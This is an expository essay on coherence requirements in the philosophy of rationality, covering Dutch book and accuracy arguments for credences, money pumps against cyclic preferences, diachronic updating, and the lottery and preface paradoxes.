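# Coherence requirements for rational agents, at one time and across time

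## What it means for attitudes to cohere

In the philosophy of rationality, coherence is the fit among a person's attitudes: her beliefs, desires, intentions, preferences and values. *Structural Rationality* (2023), Kiesewetter and Worsnip's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Each belief is ordinary, but they cannot all be true. Attitudes can also fail to fit together when a person's beliefs do not contradict one another, as when she intends to shop for groceries today, believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, and does not intend to get on her bike.

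Philosophers agree more readily about such cases than about what makes the attitudes fail to fit together. Since the 1920s, mathematicians, logicians, economists and computer scientists have also offered answers, and have applied them to committees and computer programs as well as to individual people.

### The attitudes and their direction of fit

An attitude is a mental state directed at a content, such as the proposition that it will rain. Two people can have different attitudes to the same content, as when one believes that it will rain and the other merely hopes so.

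To believe something is to take it to be true. A credence is a degree of belief, which theorists model as a number from 0 to 1, so someone who thinks a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. Ram Neta's *Coherence* uses a lottery with exactly one winning ticket to show how belief and credence differ. If there are a hundred tickets, a person can have a credence of 0.99 that each ticket will lose and a credence of 1 that one ticket will win. These credences are coherent. But if she believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one will win, her beliefs cannot all be true. Whether a set of contents is coherent therefore depends on which attitude the person takes to them.

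To desire something is to want it to be so, and people desire many things they will never act on. Intending to do something involves being settled on doing it. Bratman (1987), whose planning theory of intention shaped much of the later work, treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which help people coordinate their actions over time and with one another. A preference ranks one option above another, all things considered. Someone may prefer heavy metal to classical music and still think classical music better in one respect, such as harmonic complexity. A value is a lasting view of what is good or what matters, for instance honesty or the welfare of one's children, and one value can underlie many preferences and intentions.

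Missing attitudes count as well. The trouble with the shopper is an intention that she does not have.

Beliefs and intentions relate to the world in opposite ways. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this with a man who goes shopping with a list and a detective who writes down what the man buys. Suppose both lists include butter, but the man's basket holds margarine. The detective's list is wrong and he should correct it, whereas the shopper's list is fine and his mistake is in what he bought. A belief is like the detective's list because the believer should change it when it doesn't match the world. An intention is like the shopper's list because the person should make the world match it. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit, and they usually put desire on the same side as intention. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*,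 reject the attempt to define belief and desire this way, but the contrast remains the standard way to introduce them.

The idea of a satisfaction condition comes from direction of fit. An attitude's satisfaction condition is what must hold for the attitude and the world to match. Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, take the idea from John Searle's work of the 1980s. A belief is satisfied if it is true, and an intention is satisfied if the person carries it out, so my intention to open the window isn't satisfied if someone else opens it. The condition for preferences is less clear. Fullhart and Martinez suggest that preferring one thing to another is, at least in part, judging it better, so the preference matches the world if the first thing really is better. It is harder still to give a condition for credences, since a credence of 0.7 in rain is neither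 true nor false even after it rains.

### Structural and substantive rationality

A person's attitudes can fit together and still be poor ones. Suppose a baseball fan believes that the Orioles will win today's game. Her evidence does not support this, but she honestly overestimates how strong it is. She also believes that a win would put the team in first place, and so expects it to be in first place tonight. Her beliefs are consistent, and the last follows from the other two. She has structural rationality, which consists in having attitudes that fit together, but she lacks substantive rationality, which consists in responding correctly to one's reasons and evidence.

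But if she comes to think that her evidence gives her no good reason to expect a win, and still expects one, then on the usual view two of her own attitudes clash. An observer can see the clash without knowing anything about baseball.

People can often agree on a structural criticism even when they disagree about everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will think the first belief is mistaken and an anarcho-capitalist will think the second is, but they can agree that Ravi should not hold both. The critic also does not need to know much about the person's circumstances. Whether someone is wise to intend to go to medical school depends on her chances, the costs and whether she would enjoy being a doctor. But we need none of that information to see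 that she is at fault if she intends to go, believes that she must take the entrance exam to do so, and does not intend to take it.

But not every bad combination of attitudes is incoherent. It is unwise to intend to go to a job interview tomorrow and to intend to wear swim shorts tomorrow, even if each intention would be reasonable alone. A person could carry out both, and the pair is unwise because of what interviews are like.

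### At one time and across time

The cook, the shopper and Ravi each have clashing attitudes at a single moment. Coherence among attitudes that a person has at the same time is called synchronic. Diachronic coherence concerns attitudes at different times, and Neta illustrates its absence with Vacillating Vanya. Vanya prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla and orders chocolate. As soon as he has ordered, he prefers vanilla. If he changes his order, his preference changes back. His preferences may be fully coherent at any given moment, but he can never be content with what he has chosen.

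Changing one's mind is not incoherent in itself. Someone who believes on Monday that the bakery opens on Sundays, then reads the sign and believes on Tuesday that it does not, has learned something. A diachronic requirement therefore has to distinguish faulty changes from harmless ones. Neta gives the example of someone who has a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads on its second toss, whatever happens on the first. After the first toss lands heads, her credence for the second falls to 0.4. Her credences at each time can obey the laws of probability, but her later credence does not fit what she earlier thought heads on the first toss would show about the second.

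Many statements of a coherence requirement don't specify times, so they can be read as applying either at one time or across time. If a person forms an intention at nine o'clock, the requirement could be that she must intend the necessary means at nine, or that she must intend them by some later time.

### Five standard requirements

A coherence requirement is a rule that forbids a combination of attitudes because of how they fit together, whatever the evidence for each. Five such requirements recur throughout the literature. The wording below closely follows Fullhart and Martinez, who state the first four as rules and treat the fifth as a further case.

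- Belief consistency: an agent must not believe something and also believe its negation.
- Intention consistency: an agent must not intend one thing and intend another while believing that she will not, or cannot, do both.
- Means-end coherence: an agent must not intend an end, believe that she will not or cannot achieve it unless she now intends a certain means, and fail to intend that means.
- Intention-belief consistency: an agent must not intend to do something that she believes she will not, or cannot, do.
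- Acyclic preferences: an agent must not prefer a first option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

Belief consistency, as worded, rules out only pairs of beliefs that directly contradict each other. The cook has no such pair, but her three beliefs together entail a contradiction, so a broader rule is needed to cover her case.

The requirement that intentions be consistent has no counterpart for desires. It is common and blameless for a party guest to want to stay because she is having fun and also want to leave because she has to get up early. But she is open to criticism if she intends to stay and at the same time intends to leave. Even two intentions that do not contradict each other violate the requirement if she thinks she will not carry out both.

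The requirement of means-end coherence includes the word "now" because an agent can coherently put off intending the means if she believes that she can still achieve her end. Fullhart and Martinez describe someone who intends to officiate at a friend's wedding, believes that she must get ordained through the Universal Life Church to do it, and has no intention of getting ordained. Her attitudes cohere if she thinks that she can leave the decision until next month and still officiate. They are incoherent if she believes that she will not officiate unless she intends now to get ordained.

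Intention-belief consistency does not require an agent to be confident that she will do what she intends. A runner can coherently intend to finish a marathon without a settled view about whether she will, provided she does not believe that she won't.

In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip illustrates cyclic preferences with a philosopher planning his Saturday. The philosopher prefers working on an article, an important project he can pursue in his pajamas, to volunteering at a homeless shelter. He prefers volunteering to rewatching a television series, because choosing television over volunteering would seem callous. If he also prefers the television to the article, his preferences form a cycle, and whichever option he picks, he prefers another one to it.

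As worded, each rule forbids a combination without saying which part of it the agent should give up. Having this form doesn't make a rule genuine. Worsnip points out that one could also write a rule against hoping for something while having a credence of 0.6 in it, but nobody would accept it. The list of five is also incomplete. One much-discussed addition is the enkratic requirement, which forbids judging that one ought, all things considered, to do something while not intending to do it.

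### Four tests that are easy to confuse

People call beliefs or goals "consistent" when they have any of four different tests in mind.

A set of contents is logically consistent if no contradiction follows from it by logic alone, that is, because of its form and regardless of its subject matter. Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, offers a rough check of whether an inference holds by logic alone, which is to see if it stays valid when letters replace the words that carry the subject matter. "No fish is a mammal; some animals are mammals; so some animals are not fish" remains valid as "No F is M; some A is M; so some A is not F". The step from "Peter is a bachelor" to "Peter is unmarried" fails this check because it depends on what "bachelor" means.

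Attitudes can be incoherent even when their contents are consistent. Suppose someone intends to officiate at a wedding and believes she will officiate only if she now intends to get ordained, but she does not intend to get ordained. She is incoherent, even though "I will officiate" and "I will officiate only if I now intend to get ordained" are consistent with each other.

A different question is whether an agent's attitudes are jointly satisfiable, meaning that they all match the facts in some possible world. The answer can depend on whether the possibility is logical or metaphysical. Logical possibility excludes only contradictions in form. Metaphysical possibility is narrower and covers only what could be so given the natures and identities of things. For example, Hesperus and Phosphorus are old names for the evening star and the morning star, both of which are the planet Venus. Suppose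 that a stargazer who does not know this intends to observe Hesperus and intends not to observe Phosphorus. If we replace the names with letters, the contents of her intentions are "she observes *a*" and "she does not observe *b*", which are logically consistent. But because *a* and *b* are the same planet, no metaphysically possible world satisfies both intentions. If she came to believe that Hesperus is Phosphorus, the contents of her attitudes would be logically inconsistent too. Fullhart and Martinez define coherence using logically possible worlds, whereas Fink, who discusses Hesperus and Phosphorus, begins from metaphysical possibility.

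An agent may lack the power to achieve all her goals even when there are possible worlds in which she achieves them all. For example, a woman intends to stay at a family lunch until one o'clock and to attend a meeting at two in a city three hours away by car. She could do both if she had a helicopter, but she doesn't have one, so she can achieve either goal but not both. Whether she is incoherent depends on what she believes. If she knows how long the drive takes, she violates intention consistency. If she thinks it takes forty minutes, her attitudes cohere, but her plan will fail because that belief is false. Computer scientists often require an even stronger condition, realizability, which is met only if some strategy achieves the goals whatever the environment does, including when traffic is heavy.

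An agent's obligations, values and aims are normatively compatible if she can honour all of them together. Suppose a man aims to get his sister's medicine by tonight and to spend no money. The pharmacy will not give the medicine away, but he could easily steal it. His two aims are logically consistent, they are possible together, and he has the power to achieve both, but only by doing something forbidden. Checking only whether his aims are achievable would therefore miss their conflict with his obligations.

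The study of coherence began with bets because credences and preferences guide choices about money, so theorists could show exactly how some combinations of them guarantee a loss. Betting arguments are of little help with intentions, or with failing to intend what one thinks one ought to do, so philosophers wrote separate requirements for these. The resulting list was so long and varied that they eventually looked for a general account of what all incoherent attitudes have in common.

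## Degrees of belief and preferences: arguments from sure loss, from 1926

In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey treated the laws of probability as an extension of logic to degrees of belief. He remarked that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke those laws. A book is a collection of bets, and a Dutch book is one that guarantees a loss for the person who accepts it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey made the point only in passing, and philosophers still argue about what he meant to show.

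The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in 1937. He identified a person's degree of belief with her betting quotient, the price she thinks fair for a bet divided by what it pays if she wins. He called her degrees of belief incoherent if someone could make a Dutch book against them, and probability theorists still use the word in this sense.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

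Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.4 that it will not. She thinks 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 40 cents is a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.10. Exactly one ticket will win, so she gets back $1 and loses 10 cents whatever the weather.

If her credences added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from her instead. With credences of 0.5 and 0.3, for example, she would sell the pair for 80 cents and then owe $1.

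Ana's credences break the laws of probability, which mathematicians usually state as three axioms:

- No credence is less than 0.
- The credence in a logical truth is 1.
- If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each.

As a matter of logic, it will either rain or not, and it cannot do both. Ana's credences in these two outcomes should therefore add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1.

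A bookmaker can exploit a violation of any of the axioms. Someone with a credence of -0.2 in a proposition would pay 20 cents to get rid of a ticket that might pay $1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in a logical truth would sell for 90 cents a ticket that is certain to pay $1. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 that a die will land on one, 0.2 that it will land on two, and 0.3 that it will land on one or two. She would buy the two separate tickets for 40 cents in total and sell the combined ticket for 30 cents. If one of her tickets wins, she owes the dollar to the holder of the combined ticket, so she loses ten cents however the die lands.

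A person who obeys the axioms is safe from sure loss. Each bet that she thinks fair has an expected value of zero by her own credences, meaning that its gains and losses balance when weighted by how likely she thinks they are. A collection of such bets also has an expected value of zero, so it cannot lose in every case, because its expected value would then be negative. The argument depends on this result, since it would have no force if people who obeyed the axioms were equally exposed.

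### Why a loss would show a fault in belief

Christensen (1996) reports a common complaint about this argument, that no clever bookmaker both knows our degrees of belief and can compel us to bet. Wlodek Rabinowicz also points out in *Money Pump with Foresight* that a person can think each bet fair on its own and still refuse the whole set, because she can work out that together they lose. Ana can protect herself this way just by adding 70 and 40.

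Ana's credences still conflict even if she can avoid the loss. Christensen's own defence of the argument relies on the prices that credences support as fair, whether or not the person would ever bet. Ana's credences support $1.10 as a fair price for two tickets that together are worth exactly $1. The possible loss makes the flaw in her credences easy to see, but the flaw would exist even if nobody ever offered her a bet.

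Anna Mahtani's version, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, stays closer to logic. Sentences are logically inconsistent if no interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. By analogy, Mahtani counts a person as incoherent if they would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. Ana is incoherent by this test because she would lose ten cents whatever sentence replaced "it will rain".

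The test gives a different result for a stargazer who does not know that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet. Suppose she has a credence of 0.8 that Hesperus will be visible tonight and a credence of 0.8 that Phosphorus will not. Tickets on both claims would cost her $1.60, and exactly one would pay $1. She is sure to lose 60 cents, but only because both names refer to Venus. If they referred to different planets, both tickets could win, so her credences are coherent on Mahtani's account.

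### Accuracy instead of money

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), the philosopher James Joyce defended the axioms with an argument about how close credences are to the truth, without using bets. One common measure of this closeness is squared error. We give each true proposition the value 1 and each false one the value 0, square the gap between each credence and its proposition's value, and add the results.

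If it rains, Ana's credence of 0.7 in rain is off by 0.3 and her credence of 0.4 in dry weather is off by 0.4, so her total squared error is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. If it stays dry, her credences are off by 0.7 and 0.6, and her total is 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85. Credences of 0.65 and 0.35 would have a total of 0.245 if it rains and 0.845 if it does not. They are closer to the truth than Ana's in both cases, and she could work this out without knowing anything about the weather.

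A graph with the credence in rain on the horizontal axis and the credence in no rain on the vertical axis shows why. The pairs that obey the axioms lie on the line from (1, 0), which is exactly right if it rains, to (0, 1), which is exactly right if it stays dry. Ana's point, (0.7, 0.4), is off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.65, 0.35). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving to that point reduces the squared distance to each end of the line by 0.005. The same reasoning applies to any pair off the line. If a pair is on the line, no other pair does better in both cases.

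The argument depends on how we measure error. If we add up the gaps without squaring them, Ana's error is 0.7 if it rains and 1.3 if it doesn't, and so is the error of someone with credences of 0.65 and 0.35. On this measure the errors in the two cases always add up to 2, so no pair of credences can have a smaller error than another in both cases. Defenders of squared error reply that the simpler measure rewards exaggeration. On that measure, a person with a credence of 0.7 in rain would expect a smaller error if she changed it to 1. Under squared error, she expects to do best by keeping it at 0.7. Richard Pettigrew, in *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016), makes the choice of measure a central part of the argument and uses accuracy to support further rules for credences. Philosophers have since also used accuracy to include credences in general accounts of coherence.

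Even if squared error is the right measure, Ana should not automatically switch to 0.65 and 0.35. Her evidence may support a credence of 0.7 in rain, in which case she should lower her credence in dry weather to 0.3. If it stayed dry, her error would then be 0.98, compared with 0.85 under her present credences. The accuracy argument shows that her present credences are faulty, but she needs evidence to choose how to correct them.

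### Cyclic preferences and the money pump

Preferences can also expose a person to a loss. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the standard example in 1955, and Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells it. A dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to this offer, because it pays much more. But he prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post, because each step up carries more prestige for only slightly less money. The dean offers him these swaps one after another and takes a $20 bribe for each. The candidate ends up $60 poorer with the full professorship he started with, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

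The argument concludes that cyclic preferences are irrational. But in 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person who sees where the trades are leading can stop. Theorists make this precise using backward induction, in which a person works out what she would choose at the end and reasons back to what she should do now.

Suppose that only the return to the full professorship carries a fee, and that the candidate knows every offer in advance. If he reached the associate post, he would pay the fee to get the full professorship back. Giving up the assistant post for the associate post would therefore leave him with the full professorship minus the fee, which he likes less than the assistant post. So he swaps the full professorship for the assistant post and stops there, and his foresight keeps him from paying for what he already had.

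Rabinowicz got around this in 1997. In his version, the exploiter repeats any offer the candidate refuses, up to three offers in total. The candidate will accept whatever swap the last offer gives him, because he prefers it and no more offers follow. If he has refused one earlier offer, he will have made only two swaps and will end with the associate post. If he accepts every time, he will end with the full professorship minus the fee, which he prefers to the associate post. So he accepts every offer, even though he knows what the exploiter is doing.

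This version has its own weakness, because to reason backwards the candidate has to predict what he would do after refusing an offer that a rational person would accept. If he had acted irrationally once, he might reasonably doubt that he would act rationally afterwards. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by having the exploiter ask for the money at the start. The candidate starts with the full professorship, and accepting any offer ends the series. The exploiter first offers to go away for a small fee. If the candidate declines, he can swap the full professorship for the associate post. If he declines again, he can swap it for the assistant post.

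At the final offer the candidate would take the assistant post. Knowing this, he would take the associate post when it was available, because he prefers it to the assistant post. He therefore pays the fee at the start, because he prefers the full professorship minus the fee to the associate post. He could have kept the professorship without paying by declining all three offers. Each choice he makes by this reasoning ends the series, so the argument only has to assume that he trusts himself to choose rationally as long as he has done nothing irrational. By adding more offers, with prices that rise a cent at a time, the exploiter can extract over a million dollars.

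Gustafsson uses similar schemes to defend most of expected utility theory, on which a person ranks options by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability. Some writers have used such arguments to predict that advanced AI systems will have coherent preferences, which others dispute. One of Gustafsson's schemes works against someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a half chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose she holds a ticket that gives her a half chance of $3 million if a die lands on one to four and nothing otherwise, so her overall chance of winning is one in three. The exploiter tells her that if the die lands on one to four, he will let her swap the half chance for a certain $1 million. She knows she would accept, so the offer would give her, as of now, a two-in-three chance of $1 million.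 She prefers her present ticket, even minus a small fee, so she pays him not to make the offer. She could have kept the ticket for free by planning to turn the swap down.

### Resolute choice

Perhaps the candidate should decide at the outset to refuse every offer, and then do so. Edward McClennen argued for this policy, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person looks at all the outcomes she could reach, picks a plan that leads to one she finds worth choosing, and carries it out without asking at each step what she would choose if she had no plan. By his own preferences, a resolute candidate who keeps the full professorship without paying does better than one who pays to keep it.

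Gustafsson replies that the problem arises at the last offer, when the candidate has to choose between the full professorship and the assistant post. The candidate prefers the assistant post, so if he keeps the professorship, he acts against his own preference. Avoiding the fee was a good reason to make the plan, but by then he has already avoided it.

A defender of resolute choice might say that adopting the plan changes the candidate's preferences. But then the candidate escapes the money pump only by giving up his cyclic preferences, as defenders of the money-pump argument recommend. Or perhaps he also cares about sticking to his plans, so that keeping the professorship *as planned* is better for him than taking the assistant post. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, because having made a decision is not in itself a reason to stick to it. This is the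 hardest part of Gustafsson's case to accept, since it depends on a claim about what people may reasonably care about. Someone who values being steadfast could reject that claim and still have orderly preferences about everything else.

Rabinowicz agrees that rationality does not require resoluteness, but he doubts that exploitation proves the preferences irrational. Gustafsson himself describes a coffee drinker who has cyclic preferences and a sensible reason for each of them. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in each case she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. Rabinowicz holds that we should judge attitudes by their grounds as well as their effects, so a bad effect alone can't settle whether they are rational.

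### Planning how to respond to evidence

The Dutch book against Ana concerns credences she has at one time. Conditionalization is the usual account of how a person's credences should change when she learns something. It uses conditional credences, which are credences in one thing on the supposition of another. Suppose Bea has a credence of 0.5 that the barometer will fall tonight, and a credence of 0.3 both that it will fall and that it will rain tomorrow. Her conditional credence in rain, given a fall, is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6.

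*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states conditionalization as the norm that a person ought to plan to condition on new evidence. If Bea learns only that the barometer has fallen, her new credence in rain should be 0.6. Suppose she plans instead to have a credence of 0.5.

The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book for such cases, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Tonight the bookmaker sells Bea two bets:

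- A conditional bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it rains. If the barometer doesn't fall, Bea gets her 60 cents back.
- A side bet costs 5 cents and pays 10 cents if the barometer falls.

Both prices are fair by her present credences. If the barometer falls, her credence in rain drops to 0.5, and the bookmaker buys a $1 bet on rain from her for 50 cents, a price she then also considers fair. The table shows her gains and losses in dollars.

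| What happens | Conditional bet | Bet she sells later | Side bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls, rain | +0.40 | -0.50 | +0.05 | -0.05 |
| Barometer falls, no rain | -0.60 | +0.50 | +0.05 | -0.05 |
| Barometer does not fall | 0 | none | -0.05 | -0.05 |

If the barometer falls, Bea has in effect bought a bet for 60 cents and sold it back for 50. The side bet spreads this loss so that she also loses if the barometer doesn't fall. If she had planned a credence above 0.6, such as 0.7, the bookmaker would have bought the conditional bet from her for 60 cents and sold it back for 70, and kept the same side bet. Talbott (2008) works through another example in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* and calls it a diachronic Dutch book because the bettor cannot make all the bets at the same time.

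The bookmaker needs to know what Bea might learn. J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019) that the theorems behind these arguments require substantial assumptions about what the agent might learn. In Bea's case, it must be certain that she will find out whether the barometer falls. If it fell while she was asleep and she never heard of it, her credence would not drop and the bookmaker could not buy the bet back cheaply. If it then rained, she would make a net gain.

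### Expecting to change one's mind

Bas van Fraassen's *Belief and the Will* (1984) proposed the principle of reflection, which says that a person's current credence in something, on the supposition that she will later have credence *r* in it, should be *r*. If Bea supposes that tomorrow she will have a credence of 0.5 in rain, her credence in rain on that supposition should be 0.5.

Van Fraassen supported the principle with a Dutch book. We can build one from the bets above by replacing "the barometer falls" with "Bea will have a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow" and keeping the numbers the same. Her credence in rain conditional on that statement is then 0.6, while reflection requires 0.5, and she loses five cents in every case. Van Fraassen also compared stating a credence to making a promise. He thought that committing oneself to a judgement while distrusting one's later judgements was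 odd in a similar way to making a promise while saying one doesn't expect to keep it.

Bea could try to escape by turning down the bets on offer tonight. Rabinowicz answers with another persistent bookmaker, who adds a tiny bonus to every bet and will offer tomorrow to buy the bet on rain, whatever she does tonight. Bea can foresee that she will sell it at what she now thinks is too low a price. Turning down tonight's bets will not prevent that sale and will cost her the bonuses, so she accepts all the bets.

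But obeying reflection would sometimes be foolish. David Christensen, in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), describes a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Suppose a woman learns that she has swallowed it and will soon have a credence of 0.99 that she can fly. Reflection requires her to have that credence now, on the supposition that the drug works, but she should obviously go on thinking that she can't fly. A bookmaker could pay her about one cent for a bet that pays $1 if she can fly, then sell it back to her for 99 cents an hour later. She would lose about 98 cents because of the drug, even though her present credences are the right ones to have.

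Ordinary forgetting leads to the same kind of loss. A man is certain today that he had soup for dinner, but he knows that in a year he will have forgotten and his credence that he had soup will be 0.1. He would pay $1 today for a bet that pays $1 if he had soup, and next year he would sell it for ten cents. He is sure to lose 90 cents, but he has not reasoned badly. On some theories, what a person should believe depends partly on what is at stake. Critics object that people who followed these theories would be open to diachronic Dutch books, and philosophers have used cases like the soup case to defend the theories. In *How to lose your memory without losing your money* (2024), Darren Bradley discusses Bob Beddor's reply that such people are in the same position as people who forget.

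Another objection to the argument for reflection, from *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), is that it works only if we assume that people are infallible in ways that they are not. Without that assumption, a person who violates reflection does not face a sure loss as long as she conditionalizes and obeys the probability axioms. A person who follows some other rule for updating still faces one.

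### Christensen's couple

Christensen's main objection to diachronic Dutch books uses a married couple. Suppose the wife has a credence of 0.6 in rain and the husband 0.5. A bookmaker sells the wife a $1 bet on rain for 60 cents and buys the same bet from the husband for 50 cents. If they share a bank account, they lose ten cents whether or not it rains. Neither is irrational, since they may have seen different forecasts, and nobody thinks married people must agree about everything.

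The forgetful man is in much the same position. His present self buys a bet at one price, his later self sells it at another, and they share a bank account. The loss shows that the two sets of credences differ. To show that the difference is a fault, we would need a further reason why one person's credences at different times should match when a couple's need not. Some philosophers think there is no such reason and deny that any coherence requirement holds across time.

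Bea's case is harder to dismiss in this way. Tonight, before any evidence arrives, her credence in rain is 0.6 on the supposition that the barometer falls, but she plans to have a credence of 0.5 if she learns that it has fallen. She holds both attitudes at the same time, and they conflict in how they treat the same evidence. The woman who has taken the drug predicts that she will believe she can fly but doesn't plan to believe it, and the man who expects to forget his soup isn't planning to forget it. So the Lewis and Teller argument supports a requirement on a person's plans for updating better than it supports a requirement on how her credences actually change.

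Mahtani's test also distinguishes between the principles, since the Dutch book arguments for the probability axioms succeed under it and the one for reflection fails. Mahtani leaves open whether there is a successful Dutch book argument for conditionalization.

The comparison with the couple does not help the candidate with cyclic preferences. As Rabinowicz concedes, someone who violates reflection may have good reason to distrust her future self, but the candidate expects his preferences to stay the same. He pays the dean because of preferences he has throughout.

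## Consistent beliefs and how to revise them, from 1961

People hold many beliefs without putting a number on them. Someone who believes that the bank closes at five may have no idea what she would pay for a bet on it. According to Fitelson in *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*, the traditional view is that such beliefs cohere if they are logically consistent. This standard explains what is wrong with the beliefs of the cook who overcooked her eggs.

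Two puzzles from the 1960s gave philosophers reason to doubt that beliefs should be consistent. Logicians have mostly gone on assuming that they should be, and have asked how a person should restore consistency when she learns she was wrong about something.

### Doxastic logic

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka worked out a logic of belief in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Logicians call it doxastic logic, after the Greek word for opinion, and write B*p* for "the agent believes that *p*". Hintikka described a person's beliefs by the possible worlds they leave open, which are the ways things could be if everything she believed were true. She believes *p* if *p* is true in all of these worlds. Three rules follow:

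- Consistency: she does not believe both *p* and not-*p*. No world makes both true, so this holds as long as her beliefs leave at least one world open.
- Closure: if she believes *p*, and *q* follows from *p*, she believes *q*. Any world that makes *p* true makes *q* true as well.
- Agglomeration: if she believes *p* and believes *q*, she believes *p*-and-*q*. Both are true in every world she leaves open, so their conjunction is too.

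No finite reasoner meets this standard. Every belief has infinitely many consequences, and someone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem they entail, including those that nobody has proved. Consistency is also hard to check. The obvious method is to try every combination of true and false for the claims involved. A hundred elementary claims have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. Faster methods work in many cases, but no known method is fast in every case.

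Isaac Levi proposed a more modest reading, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), in which the logic describes what a person is committed to believing. Her actual beliefs usually fall short of these commitments. If she believes the axioms but rejects a theorem, we can criticize her for violating her commitment even though we could not have expected her to see the proof.

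### The lottery

Neta's lottery, in which a person believes of each ticket that it will lose, goes back to the philosopher Henry Kyburg's *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961). Suppose that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and that it is rational to believe anything with a probability above 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so it is rational to believe of each one that it will lose. A person who holds these 1,000 beliefs, and knows that one ticket will win, has 1,001 beliefs that cannot all be true.

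She does not yet believe any contradiction, because none of her beliefs is the negation of another, but agglomeration leads her to one. If she believes that ticket 1 will lose and that ticket 2 will lose, she must believe that both will lose, then that the first three will, and so on. The probability of the conjunction falls by 0.001 with every ticket. It is 0.99 after ten tickets, 0.5 after five hundred, and zero when she concludes that all 1,000 will lose.

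Douven's *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief* presents the lottery paradox as a clash between three principles: a high enough probability makes a belief rational, it is rational to believe the conjunction of any two things one can rationally believe, and it is never rational to believe an explicit contradiction. Kyburg rejected the second principle.

### The preface

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, reached a similar result without using probabilities. Authors often take the blame in a preface for the errors that remain, and some mean this as a statement that there are errors. Suppose such an author has checked every claim in her new book and believes each one. Readers found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she also believes that at least one claim in this one is false. Her beliefs are inconsistent and she knows it, but she seems to be behaving sensibly.

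She can be confident in each claim without being confident that all of them are true. Suppose the book makes 100 claims, each with a probability of 0.99, and that they are independent, so that an error in one does not affect the probability of an error in another. The probability that they are all true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. She should not believe that the book is free of errors, although agglomeration would require her to.

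If a book makes 100 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that it contains an error is only 0.63, which is too low for belief by a threshold of 0.99. The book would need 459 such claims before its author could believe that at least one was false. If the claims are not independent, 100 may be enough. Easwaran (2015) points out in *Dr. Truthlove* that the laws of probability allow each of 100 claims to have a probability of 0.99 even when it is certain that one of them is false. Similarly, each ticket in a fair 100-ticket lottery has a 0.99 probability of losing, although one is certain to win.

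The two paradoxes rely on different steps to produce the inconsistent beliefs. In the lottery paradox, a person's only reason to think that ticket 1 will lose is its high chance of losing, so she needs a probability threshold to get from the chance to the belief. In the preface paradox, the author has ordinary evidence for each of her claims, from archives or experiments, and ordinary evidence that she makes mistakes, so her beliefs conflict even if no threshold is correct. Both paradoxes need agglomeration to get from inconsistent beliefs to belief in a contradiction.

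Makinson himself suggested separating the question of whether each belief is rational from whether the whole set is. The author's evidence shows that each belief is rational, and nothing contradictory follows from that. He admitted the unwelcome result that her beliefs as a whole are not rational and she ought to change them. This advice is hard to take because she has no idea which claim is false, and if she dropped one at random she would most likely give up a true one.

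### Giving up the threshold

Easwaran lists Dana Nelkin, Sharon Ryan, and Igor Douven and Timothy Williamson among the philosophers who have kept the consistency requirement. Their view fits the lottery well. Someone who holds a ticket usually thinks she will almost certainly lose, but she does not throw the ticket away before the draw. If she then reads in a newspaper that another number has won, she believes she has lost, even if the newspaper misprints more than one result in a thousand. So belief seems to require something other than high probability, such as evidence connected with the fact itself.

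Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem if it stays below 1, because the same trouble arises in a big enough lottery. A threshold of exactly 1 would solve it, since a conjunction of certainties is itself certain. But that would leave people with very few beliefs, because hardly anyone is certain, in this sense, even of where she parked her car.

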